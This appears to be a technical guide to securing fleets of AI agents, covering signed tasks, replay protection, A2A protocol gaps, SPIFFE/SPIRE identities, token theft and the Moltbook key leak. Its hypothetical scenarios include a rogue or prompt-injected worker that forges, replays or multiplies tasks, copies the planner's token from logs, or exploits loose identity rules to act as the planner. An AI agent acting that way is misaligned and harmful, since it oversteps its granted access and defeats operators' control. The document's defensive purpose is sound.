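4. Check that the message is a task in a format the worker knows.
5. Check that the addressee is this worker or its pool.
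6. Check the creation and expiry times, and that the lifetime is no longer than the fleet allows.
7. Check that this creator may order this work.
8. Look for the identifier in the list of used ones. If it is there, refuse the task, and if not, add it.
9. Pass the contents to the language model.

The worker must check the signature against its own list of keys because an attacker can sign a task with a new key and enclose the matching public key. The signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the signer holds the new key.

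The identifier check comes late for a similar reason. Suppose worker 17 copies the identifier of a genuine task onto a forgery. A worker that recorded identifiers before verifying signatures would record the identifier as used, reject the forgery, and then refuse the genuine task. The worker must also look up and record the identifier in a single uninterruptible operation. Otherwise two copies of a task that arrive at the same moment can both pass, because their identifier is not on the list yet.

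Ordinary code should perform all the checks before the last step, so that signature verification never depends on the language model's output. These checks take very little compute, since a single processor core can verify thousands of signatures a second and the planner creates 30 tasks a minute.

Workers should log which check a refused task failed. Bad signatures that begin right after a software update usually mean that the planner and the workers now arrange the fields differently. A bad signature at any other time may be a forgery. A wrong addressee suggests a routing mistake or a worker that forwards tasks. A worker that never refuses anything also deserves attention, because someone may have turned off its checks while debugging and forgotten to turn them back on.

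### Late and repeated tasks

Replay means resending a genuine message so that the receiver accepts it a second time. A signature alone does not prevent this, because the signature itself does not expire.

Needham and Schroeder also designed a protocol in which a trusted server gives two programs a shared key. The slides from UT Austin describe the Denning–Sacco attack on this protocol. An attacker who has recorded an old session and later obtained its key can replay the old messages and get one of the programs to accept that key as new. The slides recommend timestamps to detect such old messages.

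A nonce would also work. The worker could send the planner a random number to include in the signed task. But the planner would have to answer while the worker waited, and a queue is meant to let the two work without being in contact. Timestamps avoid the exchange but require the two machines' clocks to roughly agree.

In the example fleet, tasks live for 120 seconds, and a worker's clock may be up to 30 seconds ahead of the planner's or behind it. The planner creates a task at 12:00:00 that expires at 12:02:00. A worker whose clock is 30 seconds fast will read 12:02:00 when the task is only 90 seconds old. To avoid refusing honest tasks, workers allow 30 seconds at each end and accept this one from 11:59:30 to 12:02:30 by their own clocks. A worker must remember the identifier for as long as it might accept a copy:

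memory time = lifetime + 2 × clock difference = 120 + 2 × 30 = 180 seconds

The full 180 seconds apply to a worker whose clock is 30 seconds slow. It may receive the task at 11:59:30 by its own clock and would accept a copy until 12:02:30. If it forgot the identifier after 120 seconds, at 12:01:30, an intruder would have another minute in which to replay the task. At 30 tasks a minute, the number of identifiers to remember is:

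identifiers = 30 per minute × 3 minutes = 90

This number is for a list that covers the whole fleet. A single worker receives one task in 200 on average, so its own list would usually be empty or contain one entry.

Even with a lifetime of one hour, the list would hold only 1,830 identifiers, so memory is no reason to keep lifetimes short. Short lifetimes are useful because they give an intruder less time to hold a task back until it does harm. But if all the workers are busy and tasks wait in the queue for more than two minutes, legitimate tasks expire, and the logs show a burst of expired tasks with valid signatures. The operators should measure queue times before they choose the lifetime.

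A worker that keeps its list only in memory loses it when it restarts, and could then accept a task it has already carried out. To prevent this, it can keep the list on disk or refuse new tasks for the first 180 seconds after a restart. An intruder who can set a worker's clock back can make it accept expired tasks, so large clock jumps should raise an alarm.

### One task, 200 workers

The planner usually doesn't know which worker will be free, so it addresses tasks to the whole pool. This weakens the check that a task is meant for a particular worker. If each worker keeps its own list of accepted tasks, it also undermines the check that a task is accepted only once.

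Suppose the planner orders the pool to rent one more server. Worker 17 collects the task and puts 199 copies back in the queue. Each copy has a valid signature, the right addressee and an expiry time that has not passed. Each of the other 199 workers checks its own list, doesn't find the identifier, and rents a server. The company ends up with as many as 200 servers, although no worker accepted the task twice. Each worker's logs look normal, so somebody can find the fault only by comparing logs from several workers and seeing the same identifier in them.

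The simplest remedy is one list shared by the whole pool. A worker must claim a task's identifier on the list before starting, and each identifier can be claimed only once. Each entry must stay on the list for 180 seconds after the claim. The list becomes a new target, since anyone who can delete entries can replay tasks. Workers must also stop accepting tasks when they cannot reach the list. Letting them continue during an outage would avoid losing work, but it would also give an intruder a reason to cause an outage.

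Alternatively, the scheduler can sign a second message that assigns the task to worker 80 by name. Worker 80 requires both signatures and can then rely on its own list, because no other worker will accept that assignment. A rogue scheduler could still assign the same task to all 200 workers, but it could not create a new task.

The fleet could also use a fixed formula to get the worker's number from the identifier, for example by dividing the identifier by 200 and taking the remainder. This needs no shared list or second signature, but a task meant for a crashed worker would wait until it expired, and workers that temporarily had different values for the pool size might both accept the same task. A shared list seems better for most fleets because these failures are hard to notice.

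### Honest retries

Most repeated tasks have harmless causes. Many queues deliver a message again if the receiver does not confirm it in time, and programs often resend a request when the response is slow. If the worker has already finished the task, it can return the stored result without doing the work again.

A crash is harder to deal with. Suppose worker 80 claims a task and fails 30 seconds later. The queue gives the task to worker 81, which refuses it because its identifier is already on the shared list. The check has worked correctly, but the task remains undone. A team under pressure may be tempted to delete the identifier or turn off the check, but either would also let an intruder replay the task.

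It is safer for the planner to notice the missing result and create a new task with a new identifier, new times and a new signature. The new task can also include a signed field that identifies the task it replaces. Only the planner can authorize the retry, and anyone reading the logs can tell it from a replay because a replay reuses the old identifier.

Worker 80 may only have been slow, and if it recovers after worker 81 has started the replacement, both will do the work. For a test run this wastes some computing time, but a payment would go out twice. The guarantee cannot prevent this because it only limits how often a worker accepts a task, not how often the work is done. To prevent a double payment, the planner can give both tasks the same job number, and the payment system can refuse a second payment for that number.

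### What A2A requires

The A2A Protocol Working Group's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* leaves proof of identity to ordinary web security, and the protocol's messages carry no such proof. In the protocol's terms, the program that sends work is the client and the agent that receives it is the server. Version 1.0 is the protocol's first stable specification, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*.

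| Part of the guarantee | What A2A 1.0 provides |
|---|---|
| The planner created the task | The server must authenticate every request, which identifies the client that made the request. The "role" field in a message distinguishes only client from server |
| With these contents | Live systems must encrypt their connections. Messages have no signature field |
| For this worker | Clients should check the server's certificate. An optional label can route a request to one of several agents, but messages have no signed addressee |
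| Recently | Messages have no creation or expiry time |
| Only once | Servers may use the message's identifier to detect duplicates, but need not |

This is a reasonable design for a planner that connects directly to a worker. The connection identifies the planner, protects the contents, and prevents an outsider from replaying recorded traffic. Signing every message would also burden simple uses, such as asking another company's agent about the weather. The design leaves gaps when a queue or broker sits between the planner and the worker, as in the example fleet and in the products from KubeMQ and Solace. The protection against duplicates is optional even on a direct connection.

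In A2A, the client creates the message identifier, and the server creates the task identifier when it accepts the message. If an intruder delivers one message twice and the server does not check for duplicates, the server creates two tasks with different identifiers. An operator searching the logs for such duplicates must compare message identifiers, because the task identifiers will not repeat.

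### What a signed Agent Card proves

A2A's signatures apply to the Agent Card, an agent's description of itself, which the card's publisher may sign. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference to the protocol's fields, also describes these signatures as computed for the card.

The publisher puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and unnecessary spaces removed, and then signs it. The client puts the card it receives into the same form and verifies the signature. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, version 0.3 introduced signatures and version 1.0 specified the exact procedure. The guide advises treating the card as untrusted input, because it comes over the network and determines where the client sends work.

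The signature on worker 80's card therefore lets the planner verify that a known publisher issued the card and that nobody has changed the address in it. The signature gives worker 80 no information about who created a task.

The planner may have a signed card too, if other agents send it requests, but that doesn't help worker 80 either. The card was signed before the task existed, so the signature doesn't cover the task. Anyone who can download the card can show it to a worker, so showing it doesn't prove that the sender is the planner. The card also has no field for a task-signing key. An operator who reads "signed Agent Cards" in a product description still has to ask whether the product signs tasks.

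A card's signature helps a client verify the card only if the client checks it with a trustworthy key. The signature may include a web address for the public key, so an impostor can sign a false card and give the address of its own key. A client that accepts any such address would accept the false card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* allows clients to keep their own list of trusted keys but does not require it, so a fleet should make this a requirement.

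### Adding signed tasks to A2A

Operators can add the missing fields without abandoning the protocol. Tasks and messages both have a metadata field, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) describes the one on tasks as a place for custom extension data. The planner can put the identifier, addressee, times and signature in the message's metadata. The signature must also cover the part of the message that contains the instruction, because otherwise an intruder could attach genuine metadata to a different instruction.

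A worker can mark such an extension as required in its Agent Card, and must then return an error to any client that does not claim to support it. But a client can claim support and still send a bad signature or none, so the worker must also run its own checks. A2A advises programs to ignore fields they do not recognise, which helps when the protocol changes but means that a worker without the extension will ignore the signature and carry out the task. If the operators upgrade 199 workers and miss one, that worker will go on accepting forged tasks and won't log any bad signatures.

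Older versions of the protocol can cause the same problem. A server must treat a request that names no version as version 0.3. If a worker accepts both 0.3 and 1.0 but checks signatures only in the code for 1.0, an intruder can avoid the check by leaving the version out. Fleets may well contain both versions for some time, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* date its connector's move from 0.3.0 to 1.0.0 to August 2026. The worker should run the check after the code paths for the two versions merge, or refuse version 0.3 altogether.

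## Giving each agent process its own identity

A valid signature on a task shows that somebody used the planner's private key, so the fleet has to make sure that only the planner has that key. This is hard because a new process replaces the planner's old one whenever it crashes, moves to another machine or restarts after an update. Each new process that identifies itself as the planner needs a credential to prove it, but does not have one yet.

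The bootstrapping problem is how to give a new process its first credential. An engineer could keep the planner's key in a locked store, but the process would then need a second credential to open the store, and a third to protect the second. Engineers call the credential that all the others depend on "secret zero". The operating system, or another component that already has reliable facts about the process, can solve this by confirming the process's identity.

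### Four sources of a first credential

The quickest solution is a static API key, a string that an engineer creates once and puts in the agent's settings. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026) calls such keys an antipattern for agent identity because they are bearer tokens that usually last a long time and are hard to replace. *Securing Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026) adds that an agent running inside a company's systems can by default read the configuration files where these keys are often stored in plain text. The workers in the example fleet read configuration files as part of their job editing code, so worker 17 could come across the planner's key without breaking into anything.

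When several programs share a service account, the account doesn't identify which one is acting. A key shared by the whole fleet has the same problem. If the planner and the workers use the same account, every worker has the planner's rights without having to impersonate it.

A cloud platform can supply a workload identity, which is issued to a running program instead of a person. The platform started the machine, so it can give the machine a signed document or short-lived token on request, and nobody has to store a key. IETF's *Workload Identity Practices* (2025) describes how programs on cloud and container platforms get credentials this way. However, the identity often belongs to a whole machine, in which case any process on that machine can usually request it.

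SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for naming programs and proving those names. SPIRE, which implements the standard, is software that can distinguish between processes on the same machine.

| Choice | What vouches for a new process | What the receiver learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static API key | Nothing, since an engineer supplies the key in advance | The sender has a copy of the key | Anyone can copy it, and it may work for years |
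| Shared service account | Nothing, since the programs share one stored credential | The sender is one of the programs that use the account | One rogue program has the rights of all the others |
| Cloud workload identity | The cloud platform | The machine or platform account the sender runs under | Processes on one machine may share it |
| SPIFFE with SPIRE | A helper program on the same machine | The sender matched a registered description | The description may be too broad |

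If a fleet runs on one cloud and its planner has a machine to itself, the identity the cloud provides is probably good enough and takes much less work than SPIRE. SPIRE becomes worth the effort when agents share machines or the fleet spans several platforms.

### SPIRE step by step

In SPIFFE, every program has a name made up of the organisation's trust domain, which is the set of systems that rely on one issuer, and a path. The planner's path could be /planner. A program proves its name with an identity document, usually a certificate. The SPIRE server signs these documents, so it is the fleet's issuer, and a helper program runs on each machine. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* uses the word "agent" for the helper, although it contains no language model. In the example fleet, the planner would get its identity like this:

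1. The operators write a registration entry, which links the name /planner to the properties a process must have to receive it. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, each entry also has a parent, which determines the machines where it applies.
2. The helper starts and proves which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud, it gets an identity document for the machine from Amazon and sends it to the server, which checks it with Amazon. The server then gives the helper an identity of its own.
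3. The server sends the helper only the entries that apply to its machine. The helper requests a signed identity document for each entry and stores the documents.
4. The planner process starts and asks the helper for an identity through a socket, here a connection point for programs on the same machine. As Evertrust explains, the process presents no credential.
5. The helper learns from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which process is calling. It then collects facts about the process, such as its user account and its place in the file system.
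6. The helper compares these facts with its entries. It hands over the planner's document only if the process matches every property on the entry, a rule that Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE* states explicitly.
7. The helper replaces the document before it expires. KubeDojo's *Module 4.8* notes that the program does not have to restart.

Steps 2 and 5 are attestation, which means checking facts about a machine or process before issuing it an identity. The guide *workload identity in a hurry* (2026) concludes that attestation leaves no first secret to protect. This is broadly true on a large cloud platform, but some machines have no platform to confirm their identity. For these machines, SPIRE can use a join token, a secret that the server creates in advance and an operator gives to the helper. The token works only once, so if a thief uses it first, the real machine cannot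 join. Operators who see this failure should check for theft before issuing another token.

The helper also needs a genuine copy of the server's certificate when it first starts, or it might join an impostor's server. The certificate doesn't need to be kept secret, but whoever delivers it has to prevent an attacker from replacing it with a fake.

SPIRE does not protect the identities on a machine from someone who controls it. The helper stores the documents and keys for all the entries that apply to that machine, so an intruder with full control could take the planner's identity along with the workers'. This is a good reason to give the planner its own machine.

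### How long an identity should last

Suppose the operators set a lifetime of one hour and the helper renews each document after 30 minutes. If the server fails just before a renewal, the affected agent can work for another 30 minutes. With a lifetime of five minutes and renewal at the halfway point, it would have two and a half:

time to repair the server = lifetime − time before renewal

A short key lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful, but it also means the whole fleet stops sooner when the issuer fails. Such a failure shows up as many healthy agents losing access within a few minutes of each other. If an operator responds by setting the lifetime to a year, the keys are effectively static again.

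Kasselman and colleagues want the issuing system to assess an agent when it first issues a document and again at each renewal. Operators should test whether their system does this, because a document renewed without a new check could outlast the conditions that justified it.

The planner can attach its certificate, which contains its current public key, to each task. Workers then don't need to keep a list of the planner's keys, which renewal would make out of date every half hour. The worker checks the certificate with the issuer's key from its own trusted list, and confirms that the name is /planner and that the certificate has not expired.

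The certificate must also stay valid for as long as workers can accept the task. With the example fleet's time limits, a worker may still accept a task when the worker's clock is 150 seconds past the creation time. If the planner signs with a certificate that has only a minute left, some workers will refuse a legitimate task. These refusals would appear in the logs as small groups of expired-certificate errors at regular intervals. The planner can avoid them by switching to its new certificate while the old one has at least 150 seconds left.

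### A rule that makes a worker the planner

SPIRE gives an identity to any process that fits the description in a registration entry. Encryption Consulting warns that if the entries are loosely written, any program on an attested machine can claim any identity registered for that machine.

Suppose the operators save money by running the planner and worker 17 on the same machine, under the same service account, "agents". They write two entries:

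- A process on this machine under the account "agents" receives the name /planner.
- A process on this machine under the account "agents" receives the name /worker.

Worker 17 matches both entries, so the helper offers it both identities. Worker 17 can then take the planner's certificate, sign a task and send it to worker 80, which accepts it because the certificate comes from the right issuer and the signature is valid. Worker 17 doesn't need to steal a key or bypass a check. The helper correctly established that it runs under the account "agents", but the operators wrote a rule that accepts this as proof of being the planner.

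The same mistake is possible on Kubernetes, which groups programs into namespaces and runs them in units called pods. In an example from KubeDojo's *Workload Identity with SPIFFE/SPIRE*, any pod in the "backend" namespace that uses the "payments" service account receives the payments identity. The rule works if only the payments program uses that account, but if a second team borrows the account to save time, its pods also receive the payments identity.

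The fault may become visible even when no program is malicious. The planner and worker 17 each receive two documents, and a program that simply uses the first may appear in the logs under the wrong name. Test results signed by the planner would be a sign of this. Operators can also look for two processes holding the planner's identity at the same time, since the fleet has only one planner.

The operators can correct the rule by moving the planner to its own machine and adding conditions that worker 17 does not meet.

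| Property | Old entry for /planner | Corrected entry | Why worker 17 no longer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | The machine that both agents share | The planner's own machine | It runs on another machine |
| Account | "agents" | "planner", which no other program uses | It runs under "agents" |
| Software | No condition | The digest of the approved planner image | It started from the worker image |

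An image is the package from which a container platform starts a program, and its digest is a hash of that package. Evertrust lists the image digest and the hash of the program file among the facts a helper can check. If the agents are written in Python, the program file's hash can't distinguish the planner from worker 17, because the running program file for both is the Python interpreter. The image digest can't distinguish them either if the team builds one image for both and chooses the role by a setting. In such a fleet, the helper has to tell them apart by their separate machines and accounts.

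Checking the digest also means that every software update requires a change to the rules. If the operators release a new planner without registering its digest, it starts without an identity and the fleet gets no new tasks, which somebody will notice within minutes. If they forget to remove the old digest, nothing appears to go wrong, but an old version with a known flaw can still get the planner's identity.

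If the planner's language model can run commands in the planner's own container, those commands may still match the corrected entry, so a command could request the planner's identity from the helper. The operators should run such commands in a separate container that cannot reach the helper's socket. Edera's product, for example, makes the socket available only to programs started with an option for it. Kasselman and colleagues also require that the language model itself have no access to the agent's credentials, since prompt injection could make it disclose them.

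Anyone who can edit registration entries, or start the approved image under the planner's account on the planner's machine, can also obtain the planner's identity. The operators must therefore keep the planner's machine and the SPIRE server off the list of live servers that workers can change. Otherwise, worker 17 could rewrite the rule that excludes it.

### A role, a deployment or a single run

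Operators have to decide whether each name refers to a role, such as "worker", a deployment, or a single run of one agent from start to exit. A deployment is a set of processes started from the same software and settings for one purpose. Existing definitions allow all three meanings. The IETF, which develops many of the internet's standards, defines a workload in its architecture draft as software with a specific purpose and possibly several running instances.

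With one identity per role, the example fleet needs only two names, /planner and /worker. The entries are easy to write and seldom change. Sharing an identity suits interchangeable programs, which Novak and Birkholz (2026) call replica workloads in *Trustworthy Workload Identities WIMSE Profile for Replica Workloads*. But if worker 17 goes rogue, the logs show only that a worker acted, and the operators cannot withdraw its identity without stopping the other 199.

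An identity per deployment separates groups that do different work. The five workers that read the bug-report mailbox receive text from strangers, so the operators may want to give them fewer rights than the rest. If one of the five turns rogue, the operators can cut off all five and keep the other 195 workers running. However, the operators must maintain more entries. A deployment can also consist of a single process. The scheduler needs this to assign a task to worker 80 by name.

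Giving each run its own identity produces the clearest record, because an investigator could trace each action to one run. An agent that had followed a hidden instruction would also lose its identity when the task ended. But if the fleet started a new worker process for every task, it would need 43,200 worker identities a day, or one every two seconds. Nobody can write that many entries by hand, so the scheduler would have to create them, and a rogue scheduler could then create one for itself. Access rules would still need to refer to roles, because someone writing a rule in advance can't know the names of future runs.

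Kasselman and colleagues require each agent to have exactly one identifier, which must stay the same for the lifetime of the identity because permissions and audit records refer to it. They also allow the credential to carry additional attributes. A fleet's operator can therefore name the deployment in the identifier and put a run number in an attribute. The issuer has to supply the run number, since a rogue process that chose its own could use another run's.

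For the example fleet, the best starting point seems to be one identity for the planner and one for each worker deployment, with a run number in the logs. In SPIRE, certificate numbers are a poor substitute for run numbers because the helper hands out stored certificates, so two workers on one machine that match the same entry can receive the same one.

### What attestation leaves unknown

According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, the verification covers the infrastructure a program runs on and how the program got there. If the rule is well written, worker 80 can therefore conclude that the planner's approved software is running on the planner's machine under the planner's account.

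Worker 80 gets no information about the text the planner's language model has read. If the planner reads a bug report that contains a hidden instruction to install a faulty build, and follows it, the helper still renews the planner's identity because the software, machine and account are unchanged. The planner signs the harmful task with its own key, and every worker accepts the signature.

More evidence about the machine would not help. Kasselman and colleagues list facts an issuer might check, including evidence from secure hardware, the integrity and origin of the software, and the configuration, but none of these concerns the text in the model's context. Reddy and Ritz (2026) separate the question of who is calling from whether the caller can be trusted. For an ordinary program, evidence about its software does much to answer both questions, but an agent's behaviour also depends on what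 it has recently read.

The check may not even cover all of the agent's own design. If the planner sends its text to a model on another company's servers, the image digest covers the program that calls the model but not the model itself. It also doesn't cover standing instructions that the planner loads from a database when it starts. Anyone who can edit that database can change what the planner does without changing its identity, so the operators should protect the database as carefully as the code.

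### What organisations do now

In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, 44% of respondents said they use or plan to use static API keys for agents, and 18% were highly confident that their current identity systems could manage agent identities effectively. The survey ran online in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned and financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

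The 44% does not measure present use. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that only 40% of the organisations had agents in production, while 31% were testing them and 19% planned to deploy them within a year. Some respondents must have been describing systems they had not yet built. Strata Identity (2026) nevertheless says that 44% "rely on" static keys. The figure also counts organisations, not agents, so a company that uses keys for one agent in a hundred could count the same as one that uses them for every agent.

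The 18% figure measures opinion, and a team that has studied its weaknesses may well be less confident than one that has never looked for them. Another 35% of respondents were moderately confident, 29% were slightly confident, and 18% had no confidence or were uncertain.

If CSA had chosen the 285 respondents at random, the margin of error on the 44% would be about six percentage points. But an online survey on this subject may attract people who already worry about it, and no formula corrects for that bias.

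In a second survey, the CSA asked how organisations represent an agent's identity when the agent acts. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports 228 responses from January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, funded this survey and helped write the questions.

| How organisations represent an agent's identity | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
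| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| A dedicated identity for the agent | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

The shares add up to 174%, so many respondents chose more than one answer. A company among the 52% with workload identities may also run agents on a shared account. The result does not show progress since the autumn survey, because the questions were different.

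Baron also reports that 33% of respondents did not know how often their agents' credentials changed, and 9% said they rarely or never changed. Only 20% replaced them continuously or for each use. The survey's summary says that 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish the actions of agents from those of people, but the detailed results say that 68% could not do so "very clearly", which is a weaker finding.

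The time it takes to set up and maintain authentication may explain some of the shortcuts, since an engineer can create a static key in minutes. When asked how long this work takes for a typical agent, 23% of respondents said one to three days, 27% said four days or more, and 32% did not know.

Many organisations would also have trouble deciding which agents need an identity. In the Strata survey, only 21% kept a real-time register of their agents. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* cites another CSA survey, commissioned by Token Security, in which 82% of organisations had unknown agents in their systems.

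### Standards and cloud services

The IETF's group on this subject is Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). Its identifiers generalize SPIFFE's, so a fleet that adopts SPIFFE names now probably won't have to rename everything later. In June 2026 the group had seven active documents, all still drafts, according to IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*. IETF's *Welcome and Chair Updates* (2026) shows that by July the current-practices draft had reached review by an IETF area director and the credentials draft was in last call, the group's final round of comments. A last call on the draft for signing web requests followed, with comments on the group's mailing list into September.

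The group took up agents more slowly. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, who work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, proposes no new protocol because it treats agents as workloads that existing standards can serve. IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) records that most speakers at a June meeting wanted the group to work on the subject. Yaron Sheffer supported the work but said that the draft read more like a shopping list of standards and did not make clear how they fit together. The chairs wanted to finish existing documents first and had not called for adoption by July. By 9 September the group had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, which is a starting point and may still change a good deal.

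Amazon, Microsoft and Google give machines on their clouds an identity that SPIRE accepts as proof in step 2. The minutes of the June meeting also link to guides from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake on workload identity federation, in which a program exchanges the identity it already has for access to another company's service. An agent that calls a language model this way does not need a static key for it. But according to the chairs' slides, vendors do this in different ways, so operators may have to set up each service separately.

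Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID, also has identities specifically for agents and an administrator role for managing them. The security firm Silverfort found that someone with only this role could take over the identities of programs unrelated to agents, as Biometric Update reports. The administrator could make themselves the owner of such an identity, add a new credential to it and log in under its name, with all its rights. Operators who use a cloud provider's agent identities should therefore list everyone who can add a credential to the planner's identity, since any of them can log in as the planner.

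## Preventing the use of stolen keys and tokens

An intruder who cannot get the planner's identity from the issuer may still steal a credential that proves that identity. The type of credential stolen determines what the intruder can do next and what would prevent it.

| What the thief has | What the thief can do | Defence that works | Defence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of a bearer token | Send requests in the planner's name from any machine until the token expires | Proof of possession | Encrypted connections alone, because tokens also leak from logs and databases |
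| A copy of the planner's private key | Sign tasks from any machine until the certificate expires | Keeping the key in hardware that never releases it | Proof of possession, because the thief has the key |
| Control of the planner's machine, without a copy of the key | Have the machine sign tasks for as long as the control lasts | Keeping intruders off the machine and limiting what the planner may order | Keeping the key in hardware |
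| The issuer's signing key | Create a credential for any agent, including agents that do not exist | Isolating the key, replacing it regularly and checking credentials against the issuer's records | Short lifetimes for credentials, because the thief can sign new ones |

Proof of possession checks that the sender holds a private key without requiring the sender to transmit it. Copying a key does more lasting harm than using it on the planner's machine, because a thief with a copy can keep signing after the operators wipe that machine. An intruder who can only use the key there loses access to it when the operators lock them out.

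### One stolen token in the example fleet

Programs often use an access token to get into a service. The token is a signed statement that names the holder and lists what it may do. Access tokens are typically bearer tokens, and OAuth is the usual standard for issuing them.

Suppose the workers in the example fleet do not yet check signatures on tasks, and run any task that the queue has recorded as the planner's. At 12:00 the planner gets a token that expires at 13:00. It presents the token to the queue when it adds a task, and to a build archive when it looks up a finished build. An engineer has left debugging on in the archive, so the archive writes every request, including the token, to a log file.

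At 12:10 worker 17, which reads log files to fix bugs, finds the planner's token and sends it to the queue with a task of its own. The queue checks the issuer's signature and the expiry time, both of which are valid, and records the task as the planner's. Worker 17 can repeat this for the 50 minutes until the token expires. A shorter lifetime would give it less time to create false tasks. The only sign of the misuse in the queue's log is that some requests attributed to the planner come from worker 17's network address.

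Signed tasks would stop this attack, because worker 17 does not have the planner's private key, so no worker would carry out its message. But worker 17 could still use the token to read from the archive, or to delete genuine tasks if the planner has the right to do that.

### Audience restriction

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. RFC 8707, an IETF standard, lets a program name that service when it requests a token. The issuer writes the name into the token, and every other service should reject it. The planner would then hold one token for the queue and another for the archive. Worker 17 would find only the archive token in the archive's log, and the queue would reject that token.

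Worker 17 could still use that token at the archive. If the queue's own log had leaked, audience restriction would not have protected the queue.

Restricting each token to one named service is mainly useful against a service that misuses the tokens it receives. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) says that this prevents a counterfeit or compromised service from using them elsewhere, but that many organisations have found it too cumbersome. The planner, the issuer and the service must all use exactly the same name for the service. If the archive moves to a new address and only two of the three are updated, the archive refuses valid tokens, and somebody in a hurry may turn the check off. Everything then appears to work, but the archive also accepts tokens meant for other services. Operators can find a service with the check turned off by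 sending it a token meant for another service and seeing whether it refuses.

### Proof of possession in two forms

Proof of possession ties a token to a key pair, so a copy of the token is useless without the private key. There are two standard ways to do this.

RFC 8705 defines certificate-bound tokens, which rely on mutual TLS:

1. The planner connects to the issuer over mutual TLS and so proves that it holds the private key for its certificate.
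2. The issuer puts a hash of that certificate into the token and signs the token.
3. The planner connects to the queue over mutual TLS with the same certificate and sends the token.
4. The queue hashes the certificate used on this connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

Worker 17 can connect with its own certificate, but that certificate has a different hash. The worker can also copy the planner's public certificate, but it cannot complete the connection without the planner's private key.

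DPoP, the method in RFC 9449, puts the proof in the request itself:

1. The planner chooses a key pair. When it asks for a token, it encloses the public key in a short statement signed with the private key.
2. The issuer ties the token to that public key, usually by including a hash of the key.
3. For every request, the planner signs a new proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address it goes to, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
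4. The queue verifies the signature with the public key enclosed in the proof. It then checks that this is the key named in the token, and that the address, time and other details match the request.

A worker should normally ignore any verification key included in a message. DPoP can safely include a key in its proof because the issuer-signed token identifies the acceptable key. If a programmer omits the check that the two keys match, worker 17 can sign a proof with its own key and the queue will accept it.

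The table shows what happens when worker 17 presents the token from the archive's log.

| Protection | At the queue | At the archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Accepted |
| Audience restriction | Refused, because the token names the archive | Accepted |
| Proof of possession | Refused, because worker 17 lacks the planner's key | Refused for the same reason |
| Both | Refused on both grounds | Refused, because worker 17 lacks the planner's key |

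Fett and colleagues consider tying tokens to their sender the more robust and straightforward of the two measures, and the example supports this view. Fleet operators who can implement only one should probably choose proof of possession, and add audience restriction for any service that cannot check a proof.

Certificate-bound tokens suit a fleet that already uses mutual TLS, but a token stops working when its certificate changes. The planner's certificate changes every 30 minutes, so the planner must fetch a new token at each renewal or the queue will refuse its requests. The queue also has to see the planner's certificate. If a proxy in front of the queue ends the TLS connection, it must pass the certificate on in a header, which has the same weakness as the header in KubeMQ's design.

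DPoP works through such a proxy, but only for HTTP requests, so a queue that uses another protocol cannot use it as it stands. The proof also does not cover the contents of the request, so someone who controls the proxy could take a fresh token and proof and attach them to a different task. Each proof carries an identifier that a server can use to detect reuse, but the standard's twelve mandatory checks do not include this one. DPoP therefore protects the planner's access to the queue but cannot replace the signature on the task.

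Both forms can fail silently. A service running older software may ignore the token's link to a key and accept the token as an ordinary bearer token. Requests from legitimate programs succeed either way, so operators have to test whether the service rejects a token sent without proof of the key.

### Moltbook's exposed keys

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and comment. Each agent proved its identity with an API key, which was a bearer token, so anyone who had the key could post and send messages as that agent. On 31 January 2026, the cloud security firm Wiz told Moltbook's maintainer that anyone on the internet could read these keys. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, Moltbook's database held keys for about 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents.

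Moltbook stored its data with Supabase, a service that gives each website a database key that visitors' browsers can see. This is safe if the site's owner also sets rules for which rows of each table a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the public key gave access to the whole database. The founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

The repair took several attempts:

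| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the fault |
| 23:29 | Moltbook closes the tables of agents, owners and administrators |
| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook closes the private messages and three other tables |
| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Moltbook blocks the changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, one with over 29,000 email addresses |
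| 01:00 | Moltbook closes the remaining tables |

The repairs closed the database in just under three hours, which is fast for a small site, but any key copied before then would still work until Moltbook replaced it. Some private messages also contained keys for OpenAI's services, which only the keys' owners could replace.

The figure of 1.5 million overstates the number of people affected. Only about 17,000 people owned the agents, an average of 88 each, and nothing prevented one person from registering a million agents. Wiz has a commercial interest in reporting such faults because it sells protection against them, but Moltbook acted on its report, and another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same fault independently.

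The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* observes that weak verification combined with mistakes in handling keys makes it possible to impersonate agents at scale. Anyone who could read one table of Moltbook's keys could impersonate every agent on the site. Moltbook stored the keys in readable form, but it could have stored only a hash of each key and compared hashes when an agent connected. With proof of possession, the server would have held only public keys, which a thief could not have used to impersonate anyone.

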